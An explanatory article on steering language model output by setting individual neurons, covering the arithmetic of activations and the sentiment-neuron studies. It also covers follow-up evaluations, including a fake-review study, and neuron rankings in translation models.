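# Controlling neural text generation by intervening on individual neurons

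## What a neuron in a language model is, and what it means to set one

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Running it repeatedly produces sentences. During each run, the network computes many intermediate values that depend on the text. To control text generation through individual neurons, someone with access to the program sets one of these values by hand, lets the computation continue, and observes the effect on the text. This doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers produced by training.

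Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network on Amazon product reviews, fixed the value of one neuron, and got positive or negative reviews depending on the value they chose. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used the same method to alter translations in predictable ways in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) shifted five much newer models towards buying or selling shares, using one neuron in each. Judging such results requires some understanding of what a neuron is and what setting one does, most of which is arithmetic.

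### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in the Amazon review network, single bytes. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

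A separate rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens more strongly. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) used one neuron to make a chat character colder or warmer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for most of their measurements and used greedy decoding mainly for demonstrations. The program adds the new token to the text and runs the network again.

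Intervening on a neuron shifts the probabilities of possible next tokens rather than choosing a token directly. The effect of a small shift can grow as the model generates more text, because each token depends on the ones before it.

### Cells in a recurrent network

The Amazon review network was a recurrent network, which goes through a text one token at a time and passes a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The usual design is the LSTM (long short-term memory). In the version that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out, each unit has a memory cell c and an output h, and at step t it computes

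cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

Here g is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and f, i and o are gates between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's value is output. The network computes all four from the current input and the whole layer's previous outputs.

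The forget gate matters most for control. If it stays at 0.99, a cell still holds 37% of its value a hundred characters later, compared with practically nothing if it stays at 0.9. Karpathy and colleagues found long-lived cells in networks trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. One cell's value started high at each new line and decayed until the next. Another cell stayed on inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, even though errors were propagated back through only 100 characters at a time during training.

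Radford and his co-authors used the multiplicative LSTM, a variant introduced in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (Krause, Murray and colleagues, 2016). It keeps the gates and the memory cell but first multiplies the previous outputs by numbers that depend on the incoming character, so each character has its own rule for updating the state. Their network had a single layer of 4,096 such units. A one-time change to a cell fades at a rate set by the forget gate. Holding the cell at a fixed value means overwriting it at every step.

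### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and contain the neurons.

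Each feed-forward neuron has two fixed vectors. The first, w, determines when the neuron is active: the layer takes the dot product of w with the (normalised) residual stream x and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a = σ(w · x). Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, call the second vector, v, the output vector. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the lot to the stream:

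x → x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, and Qwen3.5-4B, the model in the chat-character experiment, has 32 layers with 9,216 each, or nearly 295,000 in all. Unlike an LSTM cell, a feed-forward neuron doesn't carry a state from one position to the next. The layer recomputes the neuron's activation at every position, so experimenters usually intervene at every position, in both the prompt and the generated text.

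Many recent models compute a neuron's activation as the product of two numbers, a gate and a second factor, so the effect of an intervention depends on whether it changes the gate or the product. Chawla and Dhiman changed the product. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on the gate alone, before the multiplication, so a constant added to the gate is multiplied by the second factor before it reaches the output vector.

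Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single number in the output of any component, including the 768 coordinates that leave each layer of BERT. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve it for the immediate outputs of a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The narrower sense covers a transformer's feed-forward neurons, and LSTM cells belong with them for a reason related to rotation.

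### Overwriting, scaling and adding

Write hᵢ for the activation of neuron i. Nearly every experiment on control does one of three things to it:

- overwrite it: hᵢ → c
- scale it: hᵢ → k · hᵢ
- add to it: hᵢ → hᵢ + d

The Amazon review experiment overwrote the neuron's value. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives the formula for scaling, which multiplies the value of every neuron in a chosen set by the same number. Park and colleagues added the same constant at every position. As they raised the constant, the balance of buy and sell decisions shifted steadily in one direction within each of the five models, but two models shifted in the opposite direction from the other three. Whether raising a neuron's value produces more or less of a property depends on the neuron.

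Some interventions are hybrids. The audio-language experiments also tried a floor, which raises an activation only if it drops below a minimum. *TopK Language Models* (2025) adds a constant before the nonlinear function is applied, and doing this to one neuron made a model write about energy. Ablation, the standard way to test what a network loses without a neuron, overwrites the neuron's activation with its average or with zero, which is equivalent to scaling it by zero.

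### From activation to word

A toy example shows the whole chain. Take the last feed-forward layer of a transformer whose residual stream has only two coordinates, and suppose the stream arrives holding (0, 0). The layer has three neurons:

- neuron 1 has activation 1 and output vector (1, 0)
- neuron 2 has activation 1 and output vector (0, 1)
- neuron 3 has activation 0.5 and output vector (−1, 1)

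The layer adds 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + 0.5·(−1, 1), so the stream is now (0.5, 1.5). The vocabulary has three tokens, each with its own vector, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the stream. Raising the activation of neuron 1 from 1 to 3 changes the stream to (2.5, 1.5).

| Token | Token's vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
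| great | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 24% | 2.5 | 73% |
| awful | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 9% | −2.5 | 0.5% |
| the | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 67% | 1.5 | 27% |

The score of "the" hasn't changed, but its probability has fallen by more than half because probabilities must sum to 1. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. A neuron's contribution multiplies each token's probability by e raised to (activation × output vector · token vector), before the final division that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here, before that division, the extra 2 units of activation multiply the probability of "great" by e², about 7.4, divide that of "awful" by the same amount and leave that of "the" unchanged.

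How much of this effect appears in the text depends on the decoding rule. If the change had been only 0.5, the probability of "great" would have risen from 24% to 36%, but greedy decoding would still have printed "the". The greedy choice flips only once the change exceeds 1. A neuron can therefore affect the probabilities without changing the greedy output.

Most real models rescale the stream just before computing the scores, so doubling the change doesn't double its effect. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the simple route from neuron to score holds only in the last feed-forward layer. Chawla and Dhiman used a neuron in layer 9, counting from zero, of a 32-layer model, so another 22 layers process the altered stream before the model produces a word. In practice, one has to run the model to learn what those layers do with it.

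### A neuron is one direction among many

In the toy example it made no difference which intervention produced the 3. Overwriting with 3, multiplying by 3 and adding 2 all give the same result when the activation starts at 1. On other inputs they come apart. These are the changes each one makes:

| Activation on this input | Overwrite with 3 | Multiply by 3 | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
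| 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 4 | −1 | +8 | +2 |

Overwriting a neuron's activation with a fixed value discards the input's contribution and can lower an activation that was already high. Multiplying the activation by a constant has no effect when the activation is zero. Adding a constant is the only one of the three methods that changes the activation by the same amount regardless of its original value.

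All three have one form, though. Let h be the list of all activations in the layer, and let eᵢ be the basis vector for neuron i: a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Changing neuron i alone turns h into

h + m · eᵢ

where m is c − hᵢ for overwriting, (k − 1) · hᵢ for scaling and d for adding. Setting a neuron is the same operation as adding a multiple of a basis vector. With overwriting and scaling the multiple depends on the input, and with adding it doesn't. In the residual stream the change is m · vᵢ, a multiple of the neuron's output vector.

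Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding steering vectors, which are patterns across many coordinates, to its activations. Adding d to neuron i is equivalent to steering with the vector d · vᵢ, where vᵢ is the neuron's output vector. In the smallest GPT-2, a steering vector can point in any direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream, whereas changing a single neuron limits the choice to the 3,072 output vectors that training has fixed in each layer.

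The identity also gives a unit for comparing doses across neurons. Adding 1 to a neuron with a long output vector changes the residual stream more than adding 1 to a neuron with a short one. Chawla and Dhiman therefore multiply the dose by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and divide it by the length of the neuron's output vector. A dose of 0.3 then adds a vector 30% as long as the stream typically is, whichever neuron receives it. Without some such correction, a chosen neuron could appear to have more effect than randomly chosen ones merely because its output vector was longer.

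The same identity holds for an LSTM. In the top layer, changing one unit's output shifts each character's score by a fixed multiple of that change. But the altered output also feeds into the gates of every unit at the next step, so the change is confined to one coordinate for only one step.

### Why single coordinates might mean something

A neuron is only one of infinitely many directions. The usual reason for expecting it to stand for something, such as the tone of a review, is that some layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats the individual coordinates differently from other directions.

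Suppose a layer holds the values (1, −1) and the next step is purely linear, say 2 × the first value plus 3 × the second, which gives −1. If we rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). If we rotate the weights (2, 3) by the same angle, they become (−0.71, 3.54), and the result is still −1. The original and rotated networks behave identically on every input, even though the second coordinate here is −1 in one and 0 in the other. We couldn't tell from the network's behaviour which set of coordinates is the real one, so there's little point in asking what a single coordinate means.

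The rotation no longer cancels if we add a function that acts on each coordinate separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. This function turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the vector first, the function receives (1.41, 0) and leaves it unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The nonlinear function treats the coordinate axes differently from all other directions, and Ferrando and colleagues give this as the reason why feed-forward neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own. The gates and the tanh of an LSTM also work coordinate by coordinate, so the argument applies to its cells too. Reordering the neurons still cancels because, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) notes, such functions work the same way however the neurons are numbered. A neuron's number, such as 7515, is therefore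 arbitrary.

The residual stream differs in that layers read from it and add to it through linear maps, so in theory one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. In practice, its coordinates are still unequal. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. Rotating the model barely changed its prediction error, so the finished network didn't depend on those coordinates. Elhage et al. suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight, but they didn't consider the question settled.

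There is some direct evidence that trained networks use the privileged coordinates. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that an image classifier's neurons couldn't be swapped for an arbitrary rotated set. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that single neurons predict features of the text better than random mixtures of neurons do. However, random mixtures are a weak baseline, and a carefully chosen mixture might well predict these features better than the best neuron.

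A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat an interpretable neuron as one case of a feature represented by a direction. They argue that a second pressure works against this alignment, because a network may have more features to store than it has neurons, and then some features have to share neurons.

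## The sentiment neuron: one cell that tracks and sets the tone of a review

Researchers noticed single cells that track recognisable features of a text before anyone tried to control a text by setting such a cell. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text by the value of one memory cell and read through the results. Besides the cells for quotation marks and line position, they found cells that switched on inside comments in source code or inside the brackets after an "if", and cells that responded more strongly as the indentation deepened.

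In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy described similar cells in a network trained on Wikipedia. One was active inside web addresses. Another turned on only after the second of the two opening square brackets that begin a link in Wikipedia's markup. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable pattern, and called many of these conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network's state is huge and largely distributed.

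None of this work intervened on the networks as they ran. A cell that is highly active inside quotation marks may cause the model to close the quotation, or it may just vary along with other cells that do. Switching the cell on in the middle of a sentence with no quotation marks, and checking whether the model produced a closing mark, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Karpathy and colleagues reported no such test. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) argues more broadly that inspecting cells one at a time rarely supports definite or quantitative conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow.

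### From 82 million reviews to one unit

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict the next byte would learn features useful for other tasks, especially telling positive reviews from negative ones. They weren't looking for a way to control the network's output either. They chose Amazon reviews as training text because the usual sentiment benchmarks contain similar writing. The collection held 82 million reviews from 1996 to 2014, or 38 billion bytes. They trained a multiplicative LSTM on it without any sentiment labels, and a single pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors. The final prediction error was 1.12 bits per byte, compared with 8 bits for a guess that treats all 256 byte values as equally likely.

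To find out what the network had learned about sentiment, they ran each labelled review through it and kept the 4,096 cell values that remained after the last byte. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on those values. This computes

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆c₄₀₉₆

Here the c's are the cell values, and training fits the weights w and the constant b to the labels. Radford and colleagues also added an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. They used it because it worked better when labelled examples were scarce.

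The classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 232 labelled sentences were enough to match that record, which had used 6,920. The team also noticed that the classifier gave weight to surprisingly few units, one of which stood out when they looked further.

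The L1 penalty contributed to this. Suppose one unit ends at 1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, and a second unit ends at 0.5 and −0.5. To give a positive review a score of 2, the classifier can put a weight of 2 on the first unit and nothing on the second, for an L1 penalty of 2. Weights of 1.6 and 0.8 give the same score but a penalty of 2.4. The more common L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is lower for the second option (3.2 against 4) and so favors spreading the weight over both units. An L1 classifier therefore tends to put its weight on one unit even when others carry the same information.

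Radford and colleagues next dropped the other 4,095 units and fitted a threshold to the remaining one. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, the unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. The threshold classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They inferred from this small difference that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

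The unit's value also changes within a review, jumping at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In one OpenAI example, which says that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of the local tone.

### What remains without the unit

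A gap of 0.58 points is what we would expect if the other units held nothing about sentiment. We would also expect it if they held the same information over again. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, told these apart by deleting the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and training the classifier again. They used Radford's published network and four sets of reviews. These are the percentages of reviews that each classifier got right:

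| Inputs to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly, so the rest of the network also holds plenty of information about sentiment. The last row also qualifies Radford and colleagues' "almost all" claim, which they based on IMDB. The unit alone comes within a point of the whole network on IMDB, but it falls about three points short on the three sets of shorter reviews.

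Donnelly and Roegiest then trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, using SST. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, though they had 100 units to work with instead of one. The sentiment unit can't explain their success, because a random set of 100 from the 4,096 units includes it only about 2.4% of the time. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each unit separately and found a few others that rivalled the sentiment unit. The sentiment unit is therefore an unusually good single predictor, but it is neither the only good one nor necessary.

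The implications for control are less clear. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier after the network had read the review with the unit working normally. Every unit's output feeds into every other unit at the next step, so some of the information about tone in the other 4,095 may have come from the sentiment unit. To test this, they would have had to hold the unit at zero while the network read, then check what the others could still predict. They didn't do this or generate any text.

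### Long reviews and unfamiliar text

Because the classifier uses only the cell values after the last byte, a review's ending can have too much influence. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and accuracy with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what labeling every sentence positive would achieve. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra words cut accuracy to roughly 50%. When they averaged the cell values over the whole review instead, the extra words did almost no harm, though that classifier was less accurate on the shorter reviews to begin with.

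Radford and colleagues had suspected something similar when they tried Yelp, a collection of 598,000 reviews of businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times more labelled data added little more than one percentage point. With all the data, the classifier reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple linear classifier that counts short word sequences. They suggested two reasons. A network that works byte by byte gives most weight to the last few sentences of a long document, and reviews of restaurants and hotels discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in the product reviews the network was trained on.

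The Amazon network did worse on text further from shopping. The SICK benchmark asks how closely two sentences are related in meaning, and its sentences describe pictures and videos ("A sea turtle is hunting for fish"). The network's predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.792, compared with 0.868 for the best earlier system in the comparison. That result concerns the network's whole state, not just the sentiment unit, but it suggests that anything the network learned may be less reliable on text unlike product reviews.

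### Holding the unit at +1 or −1

To test whether the unit could control a review's tone, Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews from scratch while they fixed the unit's hidden state, the output h described in the previous section, at +1 or −1 at every step. These values are the limits of h's range. The unit's memory cell c keeps updating, but this no longer affects the text because c influences the rest of the network only through h.

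The published evidence is a table with five random samples for each setting. With the unit at +1, the reviews praise a pair of trousers, a replacement cord and a hammock. With the unit at −1, one review contains the phrase "A waste of time and money" and another ends with "Very disappointed". But another negative sample opens with "Great little item", and one contains "great product but no seller" and then "Broken product". Radford and colleagues acknowledged that all the negative samples contain negative sentences but some also contain positive ones.

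The paper doesn't report how often each setting produced the intended tone. It also doesn't test values between the extremes or hold any other unit at a fixed value for comparison. The table has no samples from the untouched network, which would presumably write mostly positive reviews anyway, because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The five positive samples are therefore weak evidence that the intervention had any effect, and nearly all the evidence comes from the five negative ones.

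Radford and colleagues thought the same imbalance might explain why some negative samples were mixed. The deletion experiment suggests that other units could also pull a sentence back towards praise, since thousands of them carry information about tone and fixing one unit leaves them free to vary. None of these experiments tested either explanation. Radford and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that fixing the unit's value produces text with the corresponding sentiment, and OpenAI called the unit "a direct dial" in the blog post. Ten samples, some of them mixed, can't support claims that strong. The remark in the paper's discussion of the samples that the manipulation has a "noticeable effect" fits the evidence better.

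### How often the control works

Adelani, Mai and colleagues did count two years later, in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019). They were studying how an attacker might flood a shopping site with fake reviews. The attacker takes a real review as a prompt and wants many new ones with the same sentiment. One of their methods was a multiplicative LSTM with its sentiment unit held at +1 or −1 to match the prompt's sentiment.

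They took 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and used each method to generate 20 new reviews from every real one, or 20,000 per website. They used a separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, to check whether each new review kept the sentiment of its prompt. Volunteers also rated a smaller selection for fluency on a five-point scale.

| Method | Amazon: sentiment kept | Yelp: sentiment kept | Amazon: fluency | Yelp: fluency |
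|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative LSTM, no intervention | 63.2% | 71.0% | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Sentiment unit held at +1 or −1 | 70.7% | 70.1% | 3.47 | 2.88 |
| GPT-2 trained further on reviews, no intervention | 67.0% | 67.7% | 3.23 | 3.30 |

On Amazon reviews, fixing the unit raised the rate by 7.5 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. This is decent evidence that the unit affects what the network writes, but the effect is modest given that the unit was held at an extreme value. Nearly three in ten reviews still had the wrong sentiment, far more than the classifier's error rate on real reviews would explain. On Yelp, the rate was 0.9 points lower with the unit fixed, which is well within the noise.

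The domain probably doesn't explain the Yelp result, though it may explain the plateau that Radford and colleagues found. The network without the intervention did better on Yelp than on Amazon, and Adelani and colleagues remarked that it wrote well mainly about food and restaurants. In one of their examples, it answered a complaint about a torn shirt with a complaint about a restaurant. With the unit fixed, the same complaint produced a review that stayed with shops but repeated itself and, partway through, called the store "still okay".

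The experiment is also a limited test of control. The network had just read a whole review with the desired sentiment, so its state already favored that sentiment, and fixing the unit could only add to the effect. A harder test would set the unit against the prompt, for instance at −1 after a positive review, and count how often the text turned negative. Starting from a neutral prompt would be closer to what Radford and colleagues did. Adelani and colleagues tried neither. Like their predecessors, they also didn't compare the sentiment unit with other units, a check that a later section on evidence for control discusses.

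The fluency ratings don't suggest that holding a unit at its extreme ruins the text. On Amazon, the fixed-unit reviews scored higher than the real ones, which got 2.95. That result suggests the ratings may not measure quality very precisely, but a large loss of fluency would probably have shown up. On Yelp, the fixed-unit reviews scored somewhat lower than those the network generated without the intervention, and well below the real reviews, which got 3.49.

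### Why the network has such a unit

Radford and colleagues called this an open question and offered two guesses. The first is that tracking sentiment lowers the network's prediction error, because once a customer has written that a kettle leaked, words of disappointment become more likely in the rest of the review. That would explain why the network represents sentiment, but not why so much of the information sits in a single unit. Their second guess is that this happens because an LSTM's gates multiply each coordinate separately, which may encourage features to line up with single coordinates (the privileged basis of the previous section).

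Other training runs also produced a sentiment unit. In a later version of the paper, Radford and colleagues trained a second network that differed only in how it parameterised its weights, and its best unit reached 92.42% on IMDB, against 92.30% for the original. Donnelly and Roegiest found a strongly predictive unit in their own retrained network too, but its high values went with negative reviews, as they did in a reproduction by NVIDIA. This reversal needn't mean that anything important differed. If we flip the sign of the weights that produce a unit's candidate value, its cell and output change sign. If we also flip the sign of all the weights that receive its output, the changes cancel exactly and the network behaves as before.

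*Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) describes how NVIDIA cut the retraining time from a month to about four hours by spreading the work over 128 processors. The researchers checked that classifiers using all the units still reached around 90% on SST and IMDB. They didn't report how well any single unit did or try setting one, so the paper doesn't test the sentiment neuron.

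Whether a sentiment unit appears seems to depend on the amount of training text. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained LSTMs on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit emerged with 0.2 million. Results improved with more reviews and with more units, and the best system reached about 87% on SST using all units, compared with Radford's 92%. Denk used an ordinary LSTM, so the multiplicative variant isn't essential.

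Denk repeated the procedure on emails, looking for a unit that separates spam from genuine messages, and on song lyrics, looking for one that separates happy from sad. The emails gave mixed results. In a preliminary run with other software, one unit classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 91% for all units together. Denk identified no mood unit for the lyrics, but all units together classified only 62% of them correctly in the preliminary run, so the network had hardly learned the distinction. Both collections, with about 23,000 emails and 58,000 songs, were much smaller than the Amazon one. These results don't show whether mood is harder to localise than sentiment or whether the network just needed more lyrics.

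The guess about gates is harder to assess because all of these reproductions used LSTMs, which have the same kind of gates. Later evidence from other models is compatible with it. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* finds that a range of large language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction in activation space, with positive at one end and negative at the other, and such a direction need not coincide with any neuron. But those models differ from the Amazon network in size, training text and almost everything else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gates.

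Even with the same kind of network and classifier, one unit may not be enough. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021) applied the method to music. The L1 classifier gave weight to 161 units, several strongly positive and several strongly negative, and no single unit could set the mood of a piece. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search that tries many candidate settings and builds new ones from the best. Each candidate was a list of 161 numbers to add to the weights of those units. To score a candidate, the program generated pieces with the altered network, classified their sentiment, and measured how far the results were from the desired mood. The best candidate for negative music had an error of 0.33, where 0 would have meant that every piece was classified as negative, and the researchers concluded that it couldn't reliably produce negative pieces. They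 suspected that their training music contained more positive pieces than negative ones, much as Radford and colleagues had suspected of Amazon's five-star reviews.

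## Tense, number and gender in machine translation: localised and distributed properties

A single unit was enough to predict sentiment in the Amazon review network, while the music classifier used 161 units. Researchers call a property localised when one or a few neurons encode it, and distributed when many neurons encode it together. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, describe the distributed case as a many-to-many relationship, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

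A property is easier to control through a single neuron when it is localised than when it is distributed. Suppose the rest of a network uses a score for tense that is −1 for past and +1 for present. If the score is just the activation of neuron 1, raising that activation by 2 turns past into present. If the score is the average activation of 100 neurons, the same change moves it by only 0.02, and turning past into present through one neuron would take a change of 200. A change that large would badly disturb anything else that depends on that neuron.

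How localised a property is can also depend on how we test it. We can count the neurons needed to predict the property, those the network can't do without, or those we have to set to change the output. The sentiment unit, for example, predicted sentiment very well, but the network could do without it. Bau and colleagues used all three kinds of test on translation models, though not always for the same property.

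### Eighteen models and four rankings

Each of their models was an LSTM with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder. The encoder reads an English sentence and produces 500 activations for each word. The decoder writes the translation word by word, using a mechanism called attention to weight each source word's activations. Bau and colleagues studied the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer.

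They trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and the other three only copied English. Each of the three models of a kind learned from a different part of the collection, containing 500,000 sentences.

To find important neurons without labelling any text, they assumed that separately trained networks would develop similar neurons for whatever matters most. They ran the same sentences through pairs of models and ranked neurons by how well they matched across models. With ρ for the correlation between two neurons' activations, two of the rankings are

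MaxCorr(i) = the maximum, over all other models, of the maximum of |ρ(i, j)| over their neurons j

MinCorr(i) = the minimum, over all other models, of the maximum of |ρ(i, j)| over their neurons j

Suppose neuron A's best matches in two other models have correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, while neuron B's have 0.7 and 0.6. MaxCorr ranks A first (0.9 against 0.7), while MinCorr ranks B first (0.6 against 0.3), so MinCorr favours neurons that have a reasonably correlated match in every other model.

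Both rankings can miss a neuron whose information is spread across several neurons in the other model. For example, if a neuron equals the sum of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance in the other model, its correlation with each is only 0.71, even though the two together determine it exactly. LinReg accounts for this by using linear regression to predict each neuron from all 500 neurons of another model, then ranking neurons by the prediction error.

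SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) ranks directions instead of neurons. It reduces each model's activations to the main directions that together account for 99% of the variance, then looks for the combinations of these directions that correlate most strongly across two models. It can therefore find shared information that no single neuron in either model carries.

The MaxCorr ranking was fairly stable. When Bau and colleagues compared an English–Spanish model with earlier snapshots of itself instead of with other models, 8 of its top 10 neurons and 34 of its top 50 were the same.

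### Erasing neurons and directions

To check whether highly ranked neurons mattered, Bau and colleagues let the encoder read a sentence, set some of its neurons to zero at every word, and then ran the decoder. They measured the damage in BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that compares the output with human reference translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain how it works. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. The score is

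BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

If the reference is "El Comité apoyó los esfuerzos de las autoridades" ("The committee supported the efforts of the authorities") and the output differs only in using the present tense, "apoya", the output shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.59, so changing one word lowers BLEU from 100 to 59. In practice, BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set, which makes the score much more stable.

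For an English–Spanish model, erasure had these effects:

| What Bau and colleagues erased | BLEU points lost |
|---|---|
| Top 50 neurons by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg | 15–20 |
| Bottom 50 neurons by the same rankings | 2–3 |
| Top 5 SVCCA directions | 15 |

The gap between top and bottom neurons supports the idea that neurons shared across models matter more. However, erasing five directions did about as much damage as erasing fifty neurons. The comparison is reasonably fair because erasing either a direction or a neuron removes one dimension from the activations. The decoder therefore relied most on information that aligned better with mixtures of neurons than with the neurons these rankings picked out. These erasure results already favoured directions, although the paper is best known for controlling single neurons.

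These results don't show that directions would also be better for controlling grammar. Most of the top SVCCA directions identify particular words. One detects "the", for instance, and another responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Removing this information would badly damage a translation, regardless of any effect on tense.

### Position and length

Many of the highest-ranked neurons respond to a word's position in the sentence. In one English–Spanish model, position accounts for 92% of the variance in neuron 464 and 88% in neuron 342. Eight of MinCorr's top ten neurons respond to position. Seven of LinReg's top ten depend mostly on the identity of the input word, as do nine of the top ten SVCCA directions. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, whereas a word's identity involves many kinds of information and is often distributed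 across neurons.

A network that tracks position can also use it to determine when to stop. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, had already found that a collection of hidden units in an LSTM translation system handles output length. Bau and colleagues cite this result as a finding of length-specific neurons, while Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, write that such work failed to find single units for length. Both descriptions are compatible with several units representing length together.

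Moon and colleagues looked for length information in much newer models, which they asked to shorten news sentences. Their units are coordinates of an attention layer's output, not neurons in the strict sense. They trained a small network to predict from these values how many tokens the model had generated so far. With all 5,120 units from the second layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat, its predictions were almost perfect (an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). With a single unit, it reached at most 0.38, when the prompt gave detailed length instructions. With no length instruction, the best unit reached 0.11.

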